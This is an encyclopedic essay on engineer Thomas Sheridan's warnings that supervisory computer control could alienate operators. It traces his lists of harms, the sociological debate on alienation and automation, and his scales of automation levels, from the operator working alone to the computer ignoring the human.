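# Thomas Sheridan's Warnings about Alienation under Computer Control

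## Supervisory control and the idea of alienation before 1980

Thomas B. Sheridan (born 1929) is an American engineer and professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He did much to define supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a computer, watches it carry them out and steps in when needed. His 1980 magazine article, "Computer Control and Human Alienation", warned that this arrangement could cut people off from their own work, and he was still returning to the subject in 2014. Understanding the warning requires some background in the engineering of remote control and in a much older argument about how work affects the people who do it.

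Sheridan came to the subject through the Air Force. As a young officer during the Korean War, he rode centrifuges and ejection seats as a test subject at an aeromedical laboratory in Ohio, according to his *Fellow Profile* from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the professional body for people who study how equipment fits its users. He already had a degree in mechanical engineering, and MIT let him combine his doctorate there with psychology courses at Harvard. He then spent most of his career at MIT, where he directed the Human-Machine Systems Laboratory. He also served as president of HFES.

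### A mechanical arm on the seabed

In 1966 the United States lost a hydrogen bomb in the sea off Palomares, Spain. It landed on a slope at the edge of an undersea canyon, with its parachute still attached and drifting in the current. Alvin, a crewed submersible, got tangled while marking the spot and was kept at a distance afterwards. An unmanned vehicle, CURV, made the attachments and brought the bomb up. *Superman* (Brooks and Sheridan, 1979) starts with this episode because it showed what a machine could do underwater while its operator was somewhere safe. Brooks and Sheridan had good reason to want the operator out of the water, because commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at a high rate.

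However, a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,600 metres per second. By Brooks and Sheridan's figures, at a depth of 1,600 metres a signal takes one second each way, and a coarse video picture takes two more seconds to arrive in full. An operator who moves the arm slightly therefore sees the result about four seconds later. Earlier experiments on manipulators for use in space had found that a time delay could make a task take at least four times as long.

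Sheridan and his colleague William Ferrell had proposed a way round this delay in 1967, with deep space in mind. The operator sends a compact instruction to a computer beside the arm instead of steering the arm directly, and the computer uses its own sensors to carry it out. The delay then falls between instructions rather than interrupting every movement. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) define supervisory control in terms of the control loop, the cycle of sensing, comparing and correcting that keeps a process on course. The computer closes the loop, while people set the starting conditions, monitor, and adjust from time to time. By 1984 the same pattern had appeared in power plants, modern aircraft and military command systems.

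Thurston Brooks, a master's student of Sheridan's, built a laboratory version called SUPERMAN. It had a mechanical arm, a rack of tools, a valve to turn and plastic beads that stood in for marine soil. One of its jobs was to take a nut off a bolt, which illustrates all six functions that Sheridan's *Automation* assigns to a human supervisor: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning.

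The operator plans before the arm moves, deciding that the nut must come off and then go into a box, and noticing that the box will stay in place while the next nut may be at any angle.

Programming mixes hand movements with button presses. The operator steers the arm to the nut and presses a key to record the position, then adds commands to grip with a set force, turn the hand half a circle and pull back. If the pull meets more than a certain resistance, the nut is still on its thread, so the arm moves back, lets go and takes a fresh grip for another half turn. Otherwise, the nut is free and the routine ends. Another command marks the positions as relative, so the computer treats each later position of the hand as a shift and rotation from the first, and applies the same shifts and rotations from wherever the hand starts next time. A routine recorded on one nut can therefore work on another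 at a different angle. The operator saves the routine, joins it to a second one for the box, and assigns the pair to a single button.

While the routine runs, the operator monitors it on the displays with both hands free. When something looks wrong, the operator has to diagnose the problem. If a nut had seized on its thread, for example, the arm would keep repeating the same steps, and the operator would have to work out from the picture whether the thread had jammed, the jaws were slipping or the force level was badly chosen. To intervene, the operator presses a stop button or pulls on the control stick. When the operator steers with a replica arm, the remote arm has moved since the operator last held the replica, so the two no longer match. SUPERMAN needed a special "takeover" state to realign them. The operator then applies what they have learned to the next nut, perhaps by using a lower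 force setting and a corrected file.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, assigns two kinds of computer work to separate machines. A human-interactive computer sits with the operator, accepts commands in something close to human terms and helps with each of the six functions. A task-interactive computer sits at the worksite and runs the sensors and motors. The gap between them may be distance, delay or a narrow communication channel. One human-interactive computer can serve many task-interactive ones. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, a survey whose history stops in the 1980s, traces the development of this arrangement in six stages, from a person working directly by hand to one person supervising several machines at once.

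An operator who removes the nut this way loses much of what a diver would feel and see. A diver feels the thread bind through the wrench. A SUPERMAN operator using the replica arm, which pushed back against the hand, felt a copy of that force, but felt nothing useful once the routine was running. A comparison between two numbers replaces the diver's judgement, made by feel, that the nut is free. The operator also sees less. In the scheme Brooks and Sheridan describe, the remote computer sends up only the information deemed necessary for effective supervision, so somebody has to guess beforehand what an operator will need to see.

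Brooks and Sheridan quote Sheridan's remark that engineers automate what they understand and can predict, and hope the human supervisor will take care of the rest. The supervisor, who has the least contact with the work, therefore has to handle the cases that nobody foresaw.

The trials gave some support to the idea that contact matters. Brooks compared supervisory control with several kinds of manual control on six tasks. He found that the computer could improve on every manual method, even with no delay and a clear view, except the replica arm with force feedback, which let operators feel what they were doing. The trials measured time and errors on artificial laboratory tasks, so they don't show how the operators felt. A year earlier, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, had reviewed the field of undersea remote control and set out a scale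 of levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting on its own.

### What "alienation" could mean in 1980

By 1980, writers already disagreed over whether alienation was a condition or a feeling. Karl Marx, in *Economic and Philosophical Manuscripts of 1844*, treated it primarily as a condition, though one that brought misery. He described four separations, the first of which is that workers lose the product of their labour, which confronts them as an independent power. They also lose their own activity, because they are forced to work to earn a living and feel at home only when they are not working. They lose what Marx called species-being, the human capacity for free and conscious making, when it is reduced to a means of staying alive. As a consequence, they lose one another, since each sees other people from his own position as a worker.

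Marx attributed alienation to ownership. He asked to whom the alien product belongs, ruled out the gods and nature, and answered that it belongs to another man. In his account, machines make alienation worse by throwing some workers back into barbarous kinds of labour and turning others into machines, but they are not its original cause. A diver hired by an oil company to turn a valve and an operator hired to turn it from the deck have the same relation to the company. Anyone worried about the computer between the operator and the valve therefore needs a further explanation, even where Marx's description of alienation fits.

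American sociologists of the 1950s and 1960s wanted to define alienation in a way they could measure. In *On The Meaning of Alienation* (1959), Melvin Seeman separated five meanings that earlier writers had conflated: powerlessness, meaninglessness, normlessness, isolation and self-estrangement. Jon Shepard applied such categories to jobs, comparing craftsmen and assembly-line workers in the car industry with monitors in oil refineries. He defined powerlessness as a lack of freedom and control in the work, meaninglessness as a failure to see how one's job connects with other people's, and normlessness as the degree to which promotion depends on things other than merit. Self-estrangement roughly means finding no reward in the work itself. The field grew quickly, and in a 1961 interview reproduced in *Measuring Detachment and Discontent*, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld estimated that there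 were already at least a dozen studies of alienation.

Splitting the concept of alienation into parts helps with the case of the seabed arm, because its operator may have great power over the arm and still have no idea why it has stopped. The split also let researchers test how far the harm of alienating work spreads. Critics of industrial society held that unrewarding work leaves people hostile to other groups, politically withdrawn and eager for status. Seeman (1967), in *On the Personal Consequences of Alienation in Work*, looked for these effects in a random sample of working men in a Swedish community and found little evidence of them. The study covered only one community, but it is evidence against assuming that a dull job damages the rest of a worker's life.

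Whether automation eases or worsens alienation was a separate dispute, and the two best-known answers were opposed. Robert Blauner's *Alienation and Freedom* (1964) gave the hopeful one. It used four of Seeman's five varieties of alienation, omitting normlessness, according to *Alienation And Factory Workers*, a review of the book in Dissent. As Knight (1980) summarizes the argument in *Back to Work*, alienation had risen as industry moved from craft work to machine work to the assembly line, because each step cut jobs into smaller and more repetitive pieces. Continuous-process automation, as in an oil refinery, would reverse the trend. The plant would take over the fragmented tasks, and the worker would move from manual operation to technical supervision.

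That last phrase could almost describe Sheridan's operator, and Blauner had some evidence for it. Workers in an automated refinery were much less alienated than common sense would suggest. The reviewer in *Alienation And Factory Workers* accepted this finding but objected that Blauner came close to treating alienation as a lack of job satisfaction. The objection seems right, if limited. A contented refinery worker may still have no say over what the refinery makes or who profits from it, and would then still be alienated in Marx's sense.

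Harry Braverman made the opposite forecast in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He held that management under capitalism separates the conception of work from its execution, so that planning and knowledge move to a small group in or near management and everybody else carries out instructions. In a passage quoted in The Next Layer's *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, he writes that hand and brain become "not just separated, but divided and hostile". In his view, automation continues this process by subdividing jobs further, making them more routine and tightening managers' control. He also argues that as firms grew, administration became a labour process organised like the factory, and alienated labour entered the management apparatus itself.

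Knight, writing in the same year as Sheridan's article, criticized both camps. Sociologists like Blauner, Knight argued, took the structure of the workplace for granted and asked only how workers felt about it. Braverman questioned that structure but hardly discussed how workers experience their jobs, and on automation he relied mainly on one researcher, James Bright of the Harvard Business School, although many other studies existed. The division persisted. Haddad and Senter (2017), in *The Relationship of Technology to Workers' Alienation*, find that research on technology and work through much of the twentieth century followed one approach or the other.

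The seabed arm could support either forecast, depending on who programs it. In Brooks's laboratory, the person who ran the nut routine could also write it, watch it fail and rewrite it. That is a bigger job than turning a wrench, and it fits Blauner's forecast. But once a single button runs the routine, a company can have an engineer write it ashore and pay somebody else to press the button. This separates conception from execution, as Braverman predicted. The hardware is the same in both cases, but the employer divides the six functions differently.

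Sheridan also drew on a worry unrelated to employers. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings, raised it in *God and Golem, Inc*. The book appeared in 1964 and grew out of lectures from 1962, as the essayist Arbesman notes. It retells "The Monkey's Paw", a 1902 story by W. W. Jacobs in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death. In a passage that Plays on Ideas' *Of Gadgets and People* (2012) reproduces, Wiener argues that magic is literal-minded and grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected automation to behave the same way.

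Looking back on the 1980 article, Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, credits Wiener with the point that a computer, like the Golem of Jewish legend, does what its program specifies, which may differ from what its users want and expect. The nut routine has this flaw. It takes low resistance as the sign of a free nut, but the jaws also meet low resistance when they have slipped off the nut. The arm would then move to the box, open its jaws over it and return, carrying out every command correctly but leaving the nut on the bolt.

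## Sheridan's warning of 1980 and how his list of harms grew

Sheridan published "Computer Control and Human Alienation" in October 1980 in *Technology Review*, MIT's magazine. The article was about people who cannot tell what their machines are doing, and the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania the year before was an obvious example. A valve stuck open, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators took an indicator light to mean that the valve had shut, but the light showed only whether the control system had sent the signal. In a 1986 presidential address to HFES, reprinted in Hancock's *The Human Face of Technology*, Richard Hornick quotes the presidential commission on the accident, which found that for four days even the plant's managers were unclear about how serious it was. Sheridan later remarked that the nuclear industry suddenly "discovered" human factors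 after the accident.

Sheridan briefly summarized the article in 2014. He wrote that computer automation had alienated its users because they often did not understand how it worked or why it did what it did, and so did not quite trust it. They admitted that it could do marvellous things, but they sometimes expected it to know more than it did, which could get them into trouble, especially in abnormal conditions.

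These complaints, about too little trust and too much, have the same source. Someone who does not know how a machine works cannot tell when it is reliable. For example, the operator of the seabed arm might not know that the nut routine uses only resistance to detect whether a nut has come off. That operator could waste time checking a hundred nuts that came off properly, then trust the arm the one time its jaws had slipped.

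Sheridan summed up his own article thirty-four years later and probably favoured whatever still interested him, so an earlier reading is useful. In *Alienation and Computer User Attitudes*, a study of how students felt about computers, Minch and Ray (1986) took four complaints from the article: computers invade people's lives and make them dependent; they seem magical and are hard to understand; they make operators remote from their jobs; and society stops believing that hard work leads to success, because machines can do the work.

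The 2014 summary includes only the second of these, the mystery. The complaint about hard work is much broader than anything in the summary, since it concerns what a whole society believes about effort and would apply even to people who never use a control panel. Sheridan seems to have dropped it, as it is missing from both of his later lists, although the longer one includes a personal version, the user's sense of not being productive.

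### Six meanings and twelve

The shorter list, from *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, concerns the telerobot, a machine that does simple tasks by itself at a distance while a human supervisor instructs and monitors it. Sheridan thought that telerobots were likely to be alienating at work, and gave six meanings of the word. The essay reviews three phases of research, the last ending in 1985, but it also mentions the shooting down of a civilian aircraft over the Persian Gulf, which happened in July 1988, so Sheridan must have finished or revised this version after that. The Italian journal *Studi organizzativi* printed it in a special issue in 2020.

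The longer list comes from his presidential address of 1991, which survives in note form. In a preface dated March 2005, Hancock refers to Sheridan's contribution as notes and explains that some former presidents had revised their addresses from notes for the collection. The printed text still contains an editor's query about a repeated passage. Some of the wording may therefore be later than 1991. The address probably came after the essay, but the gap could be small.

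| Meaning of alienation in *Forty-five years* | Nearest item in the 1991 address |
|---|---|
| Operators lose hands-on contact with the product | Physical and temporal separation from the task |
| Their functions change, which may bring deskilling and loss of identity | Deskilling |
| They do not understand what the telerobot will do next, and become mystified and anxious | Mystification and misplaced trust |
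| They feel dependent on the machine and therefore inferior to it | Intimidation by the computer's power |
| They feel that the machine is enslaving them | Sense of enslavement |
| They abandon responsibility for what the telerobot does | Diffusion and abandonment of responsibility |
| No counterpart | Threatened or actual unemployment |
| No counterpart | Erratic mental workload |
| No counterpart | Centralization of management control and loss of worker control |
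| No counterpart | Desocialization |
| No counterpart | Technological illiteracy |
| No counterpart | Sense of not being productive |

The short list concerns only an operator and a machine. The additions of 1991 bring in managers, who can cut jobs and centralize decisions, and colleagues, whom the operator no longer meets. These additions change the kind of claim Sheridan was making, because a better control panel might fix most of the harms on the short list but would do little about job cuts. The address also leaves out the essay's connection between deskilling and a loss of identity, and mentions only deskilling.

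A year after the address, Sheridan (1992) ended his long technical book *Telerobotics, Automation and Human Supervisory Control* with a chapter on social implications. *Social Implications*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides that cites the book, gives some idea of how this material reached engineering students. Its list of problems for the individual is close to the 1991 address, with employment, centralization, deskilling and illiteracy, but it also restores identity, next to desocialization. A second list, of problems for society, includes loss of privacy, robot spies, smart weapons and damage to natural resources. The slides draw on several authors, so these additions may not be Sheridan's. One slide credits him by name with a set of issues for the future, the first of which is how people are to retain responsibility and accountability. Hancock refers readers to Sheridan's *Humans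 and Automation* (2002) for a much fuller account of his work on automation.

### Separation from the task and from other people

Physical separation is the easiest of the twelve items to understand because it is the purpose of remote control. Fowkes (1994), in *The Essential Role of Human Factors in Advanced Technology*, describes a US Bureau of Mines programme that aimed to remove workers from the hazardous parts of underground mines. The Bureau concentrated on the continuous miner, a coal-cutting machine, and studied sensors that could find the boundary between coal and rock. A worker who once stood near the cutting head would then know the coal face only through sensor readings.

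Supervisors are also separated in time from the machine's actions, though this is less obvious. They give instructions before the machine acts, so if something goes wrong hours later, somebody on the previous shift may have made the decision that led to it. Sheridan thought telerobots were likely to be alienating, but he accepted that they made hazardous work safer and did not propose to remove all of this separation.

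In Sheridan's account, deskilling begins when a worker's function changes. Industrial robots were already proven at paint spraying and spot welding. A paint sprayer who now watches a robot no longer practises the movements of his trade, and may find it hard to say what his trade has become. But a man who never cared much for spraying could lose the skill without feeling any loss of identity.

Mental workload becomes erratic when the computer takes over the steady part of a job, leaving the person with little to do for long stretches and then a great deal at once. In 2014 Sheridan gave an example from air traffic control. He wrote that there was pressure to let automation look for possible collisions and alert the controller when one threatened. The controller would then have to drop some unrelated task, look at the screen, understand the situation, decide what to do and contact the aircraft,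 perhaps without enough time. The average workload in such a job might be comfortable, so measuring only the average would not reveal the problem.

Desocialization means losing contact with other people at work. When one person supervises several machines from a console, the crew that used to run them is no longer there to talk to. In *Virtuality in Human Supervisory Control*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues tested a milder arrangement, in which the team still exists but its members sit apart. They put 96 people, mostly in or near their twenties, in teams of four to run a simulated gas network, with one area each. Members of half the teams worked in the same place, while the rest worked apart and were connected by video and telephone.

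The teams in the same place generally performed better, but this result may not apply to work that people can do alone. The task depended heavily on coordination because changes to the overall flow of gas carried large financial penalties. Performance is also an imperfect measure of Sheridan's concern, because an isolated operator may still do the job very well.

### Loss of power at work

Unemployment can follow directly from the arrangement Sheridan helped to design, in which one person supervises many machines. The threat of unemployment matters too, because an operator who teaches a robot each step of a job may suspect that he is training his replacement, and so have a reason to withhold some of what he knows. Fowkes interviewed fifty people who knew the mining industry and reports that some companies had cut managerial jobs too, partly by using computers to collect and pass on information.

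This item is hard to reconcile with Sheridan's claim in the same address that automation "has not replaced people and never will". He probably meant that some human role would always remain, usually that of supervisor. He could not have known in 1991 that this would hold, and even if it is true of people in general, it does not help someone who has lost their job.

Centralization happens when a computer network lets a few people see and direct what many people used to run locally. Stanton and colleagues mention an energy distribution company that had gone from 12 control centres to four and might end up with one. The moves disrupted the lives of workers and their families. The example shows that control moved to fewer places, but not whether the engineers in the remaining centres lost their say in how to do the work, as Sheridan's wording suggests, or gained more.

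Brey (1999) defines worker autonomy as workers' control over their own work situation, and holds that digital networks can either threaten or enhance it. This seems clearer than Sheridan's phrase, which combines the concentration of management control with workers' loss of control. The first does not necessarily lead to the second.

Technological illiteracy has a lot to do with power. Once the instructions for a job are in software, anyone who cannot read or change the software has to rely on somebody who can. Fowkes found that mining companies were hiring young engineers who knew computers and the latest programs. An older miner in one of these companies might know far more about the roof and the coal seam, and still have to ask a new graduate why the machine had stopped. Calling this the miner's illiteracy puts the fault with him, but one could equally say that the designers built the system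 for somebody else.

### States of mind

Sheridan's essay explains intimidation by arguing that operators come to feel dependent on the machine "and therefore inferior" to it. The inference is weak as it stands, since people depend on lifts and bridges without feeling inferior to them. It is more plausible when the machine does something that a person used to take pride in, and does it faster. For example, a dispatcher might think that a computer's schedule will leave a lorry stranded, but be unable to work out how the computer arrived at it. She might let the schedule stand because it looks like the result of a calculation and she has only a hunch that it is wrong.

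The 1991 address also lists seven conditions for trusting a machine, including reliability, familiarity, a clear account of what the machine is about to do, and the user's dependence on it. So Sheridan treats dependence as part of trust in one list and as a source of inferiority in the other. Perhaps both are right, but then a designer would need to know how much dependence is healthy, and Sheridan doesn't say how to tell in either list.

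Mystification means that an operator cannot tell what the machine will do next. Sheridan links it with anxiety in the essay and with misplaced trust in the address. Misplaced trust is probably more dangerous, since an anxious operator at least keeps watching. His later example was Asiana 214, an airliner that crashed at San Francisco in 2013 after its crew failed to notice a change in the automatic throttle.

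Turkle (1980) argues in *Computer as Rorschach* that ideas about computers, experts' as much as the public's, can carry feelings about politics or private life. Her title compares the computer to the inkblots that psychologists use to draw out a person's preoccupations. If she is right, a worker who calls the new computer sinister may be talking about the company that bought it. Sheridan's remedy for mystification, which is to explain the machine, would then not address the complaint.

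A year after Sheridan's article, Zuboff (1981), in a working paper for MIT's Sloan School of Management, gave an example of the sense of not being productive. Thomas Lindstrom, an airline pilot, found that his job had turned into monitoring a set of computer controls. On a good flight he had nothing to do. His training had cost thousands of dollars, and he was bored and angry at having to "babysit a control panel". By the airline's measure he was presumably as productive as ever, since the passengers still arrived, but he didn't feel productive. Sheridan saw this mismatch, and called productivity a noble aim so long as the word covered workers' own feeling of being productive as well as output per unit of resources.

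The sense of enslavement reverses the relationship that engineers had in mind, in which the machine serves the operator. Sheridan himself calls the telerobot a "slave" to its supervisor. The feeling can arise when the machine sets the pace and form of the work, as when a clerk spends the day answering prompts and entering figures in whatever order the program requires. Minch and Ray's questionnaire includes the statement "I usually have to make my work fit the computer". The MIT slides quote the robotics pioneer Joseph Engelberger, who said in 1981 that it would always be far easier to "make a robot of a man" than to make a robot like a man. Sheridan was describing how operators might feel, and people can feel trapped even in paid work that they are free to leave, though enslavement is a strong word for such work.

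### Giving up responsibility

The remaining item concerns what people do, and in it Sheridan combines the diffusion of responsibility with its abandonment. Diffusion comes from how an organisation has arranged the work. A designer, an installer, a maintenance crew and an operator all contribute to what the machine does, so each can blame the others. Abandonment is the operator's own response, when he stops regarding himself as responsible for what the machine does.

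Sheridan wrote in 2014 that when hardware breaks, people can usually detect the fault and assign blame. More often the situation is unclear because the weather or traffic is unusual, nobody designed the software for exactly what occurred, or someone has slightly misunderstood what information the automation had or what it was doing. In such cases, everyone can deny responsibility without lying.

The MIT slides give the example of APACHE, a system that gives a prognosis for seriously ill patients and that hospitals could use when deciding whether to withdraw life support. Doctors can consult it as a tool and still make up their own minds, or they can come to treat it as an authority and accept its recommendations by default, with little scrutiny. This shift can happen without anyone choosing it. For example, a doctor might agree with the system nine times after careful thought, then agree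 the tenth time because it was right the previous nine.

The word "abandon" implies that the operator had a fair share of responsibility to begin with, which is sometimes doubtful. Sheridan pointed out in 2014 that people need time to work out what has gone wrong and recover control, sometimes much longer than the designers expect. If an operator had ten seconds to understand a fault that no one had foreseen, he may be right to say it was not his doing.

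Even so, the loss of responsibility was probably the harm that mattered most to Sheridan. The essay's whole passage on alienation comes under the question of how to retain human responsibility.

### One word for several kinds of harm

Neither list defines alienation clearly enough for a reader to decide whether another item belongs on it. In the essay, alienation "takes on several meanings". In the address, Sheridan writes that alienation *is* each of the twelve items in turn, though they are not all the same kind of thing.

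Separation from the task, centralized control and actual unemployment are facts about jobs that an observer could establish without asking how anyone felt. Intimidation and the sense of enslavement are feelings, which only the person who has them can report. Misplaced trust and abandoned responsibility are safety hazards that threaten passengers and patients at least as much as they threaten the operator, who may not be unhappy.

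Job satisfaction, which researchers often turn to in such cases, cannot cover this range. Minch and Ray gave 257 students a questionnaire on alienation from computers and a single question about their satisfaction with using them. More alienated students tended to be less satisfied, but with a correlation of -0.40, each measure accounted for only about 16 per cent of the variation in the other. The true link may be stronger, because a single question is a crude measure of satisfaction. Minch and Ray concluded that dissatisfaction and alienation were related but not identical.

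Their scale is also a flawed substitute for Sheridan's list because it surveys only attitudes. Agreeing with the statement "I trust computers" lowers a person's alienation score, whether or not the computer deserves the trust. An operator with the misplaced trust that Sheridan feared would therefore score as less alienated than a colleague with sensible doubts.

Sheridan's claims fit the sociologists' categories poorly from the start. Minch and Ray sorted the complaints from the 1980 article under Seeman's headings, placing dependence on computers under powerlessness and the mystery of computers under meaninglessness. They put the remoteness of operators from their jobs under self-estrangement, which means a lack of reward in the work itself. But remoteness describes where the operator is, and some people might enjoy operating a mechanical arm on the seabed from a warm cabin more than they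 enjoyed diving.

Minch and Ray had written questions to measure feelings of alienation along six dimensions, but the answers did not fall into the six groups expected from the theory. The clearest split was between questions about using a computer oneself and questions about computers in general, such as whether they take people's jobs. A person can evidently be comfortable using a computer and still dislike the effects of computers on society.

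About half the students answered the questionnaire again after a sixteen-week computer course. They found computers much less incomprehensible and felt less powerless. Their general alienation, meaning their outlook on life overall, had not changed significantly. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Still, it seems that teaching can reduce mystification without changing a deeper estrangement, which is a reason to treat the two separately.

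Separating causes from effects would help, and Stanton and colleagues used a model by Hackman and Oldham that does this. It starts with five characteristics of a job: the variety of skills it uses, whether it has a visible outcome, how much it affects other people, and how much freedom and feedback it gives. It then covers three states of mind in the worker: finding the work meaningful, feeling responsible for the outcome, and knowing how well one is doing.

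Much of Sheridan's list fits this model. Separation from the task can hide the outcome, deskilling reduces variety, and centralization may take away freedom. These changes might then weaken the feeling of responsibility, and researchers could test whether they do, for example by giving some operators more feedback than others. Shepard had framed his question this way in *Man-Machine Relationships, Attitudes Toward Work and Meanings in the Work Role*, asking whether a worker's relationship to technology influences his integration into the work role or his separation from it. One limit of the model is that its job characteristics come from a questionnaire, so they describe the job as the worker sees it.

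Sheridan includes insecurity and isolation under alienation. Fowkes's review of the literature on new technology for the mining industry lists alienation, boredom, stress, job insecurity and isolation as separate risks, which is probably the more natural usage.

The best defence of his usage is that most of the items have a common cause, a computer that has come between a person and the work. Some of them may also cause one another. An operator who is out of touch with the task may lose the knowledge needed to judge the machine, rely on it too much, and eventually stop feeling answerable for what it does. Unemployment does not fit this defence, because people who have lost their jobs have no work for a computer to separate them from.

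### Ownership, and the machine as alien

Marx would have recognised several of Sheridan's items but explained them differently. He argued that workers lose the product because somebody else owns it, while Sheridan thought they lose it because they no longer touch it. Sheridan names machines and job design as causes and does not mention ownership in either list.

If the operators of a refinery bought it and ran it as a cooperative, they would own the product and could vote on whether to automate and whether to dismiss anyone. Marx's main complaint would no longer apply, and two of Sheridan's harms, unemployment and centralized management, would become easier to prevent. But the member at the console on a night shift would be as far from the process as before, would have just as little to do until an alarm sounded, and might still believe a wrong reading. Some of the harms Sheridan identified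 could therefore remain after a change of owner. Nor would a better display resolve Marx's complaint, because hired operators would still have no claim on the oil.

Radical critics of the period thought that engineers looked for the cause in the wrong place. *Technology, Freedom and Individual Autonomy* (1979), from a Lehigh University newsletter, disputes the belief that technology is a morally neutral tool with no active part in questions of political power. Science for the People's *Where Is Automation in Manufacturing Headed?* accepts that automation shifts control from people to machines, but insists that this shift be seen in its organisational context. It argues that some person is always responsible for what a machine tool does, and that the reasons for automating lie in the politics and ambitions of the people who promote it.

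This criticism seems right about centralization and unemployment, because a computer causes neither unless an employer decides on it, and Sheridan lists the results without mentioning the decision. It applies less to mystification and erratic workload, which can trouble an operator under any employer. Sheridan also cared about power, and wanted operators to have a part in decisions about introducing and using such machines, although that would leave ownership unchanged.

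By 2014 his emphasis had changed again. His earlier lists described operators becoming estranged from their work and from other people. Now, in *HindSight*, a magazine for people in air traffic control, he called automation itself "an alien being", and the danger was that people would misread it. They need training, time and experience with it before they can trust it to the right degree.

The article still covers uneven workload and unclear responsibility, but it leaves out unemployment, isolation and the sense of enslavement. This may be partly because of its readership, since a controller with aircraft on the screen mostly needs to know what the system is doing. The omissions make the problem look easier to cure than it did in 1991. Training could have taught Zuboff's pilot everything about his autopilot, but he would still have had nothing to do on a good flight.

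## The argument among control engineers over how far to automate, 1981 to 1991

Sheridan published his 1980 warning in a magazine for general readers. In August 1981 he raised the subject with the control engineers who designed the machines, at the world congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) in Kyoto. The title of the proceedings, *Control science and technology for the progress of society* (1982), suggests that the organisers were open to it. Sheridan shared a plenary paper at the congress with Tibor Vámos, a Hungarian computer scientist who became IFAC's president that year, and Shuhei Aida, a Japanese engineer. IFAC's journal *Automatica* printed the paper in 1983 as "Adapting automation to man, culture and society". The same issue included *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which argued that automation may add to the problems with human operators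 instead of removing them.

IFAC had a committee on the social effects of automation from 1971. Mårtensson and Černetič (2002) write in *IFAC 2002 Milestone Report for the area "Social Impact of Automation"* that the committee's early aims were to make every control engineer aware of the social effects of their work and to have a smaller group study those effects closely. They count the Kyoto paper as one of the field's two milestones.

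The paper came out when interest in the subject was at its height. Černetič, Strmčnik and Brandt (2002), in *Revisiting the Social Impact of Automation*, searched three citation databases and found 24 publications on the subject from 1976 to 1980, 60 from 1981 to 1985 and 38 from 1986 to 1990. Some of the rise came from general growth in writing about automation, since the subject's share of that writing rose only from 3.4 to 4.9 per cent. The counts are small and depend on the choice of keywords, but the peak in the early 1980s is fairly clear.

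Černetič and colleagues credit the Kyoto paper with the claims that automation changes the content and manner of work in ways that alienate workers, and that it redistributes jobs. IFAC's members disagreed at the time about automation's effect on employment. Brödner and Martin argued in 1981 that Germany had lost 1.7 million jobs, mainly to computer-aided automation, while Rijnsdorp reported the same year that no economy-wide evidence connected more automation with fewer jobs. Redistribution is a more moderate claim than mass unemployment, though Černetič and colleagues add that redistribution hurts workers with few qualifications most.

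The Kyoto paper also addressed how much automation is proper. Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991) report in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors* that the Kyoto paper used a scale of "degrees of assistance" that a computer might give a human supervisor. With such a scale, an engineer has to decide how much of each decision the computer should take over, rather than simply whether to automate a job.

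### Ten rungs, and two shorter ladders

Sheridan and Verplank had already set out such a scale, with ten levels, in their 1978 report on undersea vehicles. Sheridan used a six-level version in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* and a nine-level version in his 2014 article for air traffic controllers.

| Ten rungs, 1978 | Six rungs, late 1980s | Nine rungs, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The human does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out | 1. The human does the whole task | 1. The computer gives no help |
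| 2. The computer helps by working out the options | No counterpart | 2. The computer suggests many ways to do the task |
| 3. The computer helps work out the options and suggests one, which the human need not follow | No counterpart | 3. The computer ranks the alternatives |
| 4. The computer selects an action, and the human may or may not do it | No counterpart | 4. The computer recommends one way |
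| 5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves | 2. The computer proposes one action as the best, and the telerobot carries it out if the human approves | 5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6. The computer selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it | 3. The telerobot acts at a particular time unless the human objects | 6. The computer allows a restricted time for a veto, then acts |
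| 7. The computer does the whole job and always tells the human what it did | 4. The telerobot acts and always reports | 7. The computer acts and always informs the human |
| 8. The computer does the whole job and tells the human only if asked | No counterpart | 8. The computer acts and informs the human only if asked |
| 9. The computer does the whole job and tells the human if it decides that the human should know | 5. The telerobot acts and reports if it decides that the human should know | No counterpart |
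| 10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and if it does the job, decides whether to tell the human | 6. The telerobot acts and ignores the human | 9. The computer acts and ignores the human |

A task from the oil industry shows how much changes between neighbouring levels of automation. Martin and colleagues describe computers that calculate the best settings for a whole process and propose changing them all together. An operator usually works with one limit at a time. For example, he may know never to let temperature 703 go above 435 degrees, because coke would then build up in a vessel called the flasher. The computer proposes 439 degrees, along with raising flow 695 by 0.7 per cent and lowering pressure 706 by 0.8 bar to compensate for the extra heat.

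At the first level of the 1978 scale, the operator works out the settings himself and gives them to the control system to hold. At the second, the computer lists combinations of settings that should be safe. At the third it also suggests one of them, and at the fourth it presents only one, which he can enter or ignore. At these four levels, nothing changes in the plant unless the operator enters the new settings. At the fifth he only has to press a key to approve them, but the temperature stays where it is if he doesn't.

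At the sixth level of automation, the computer no longer needs the operator's approval to act, but he can still veto the action. The screen might announce that the temperature will rise in ten minutes unless he objects. He has the same information as at the fifth level and could reach the same decision. But if he has gone to look at a leaking pump, the change goes ahead, whereas at the fifth level it would not.

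At the seventh level, the operator is told of the change after the program has already raised the temperature to 439 degrees. He may be able to lower it again, but he cannot prevent the change. At the eighth, the program tells him only if he asks, which he will probably do only if he already suspects something. At the ninth, it reports the change if it meets a rule that a programmer wrote beforehand about what an operator needs to know. At the tenth, the program also decides whether to adjust the process at all, and the operator might not learn of the new temperature until coke appears in the flasher.

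The top level is starker in Sheridan's later lists, where the computer ignores the human. The six-level list also omits the case where the computer informs the operator if he asks, and the nine-level list omits the case where the computer decides whether to tell him.

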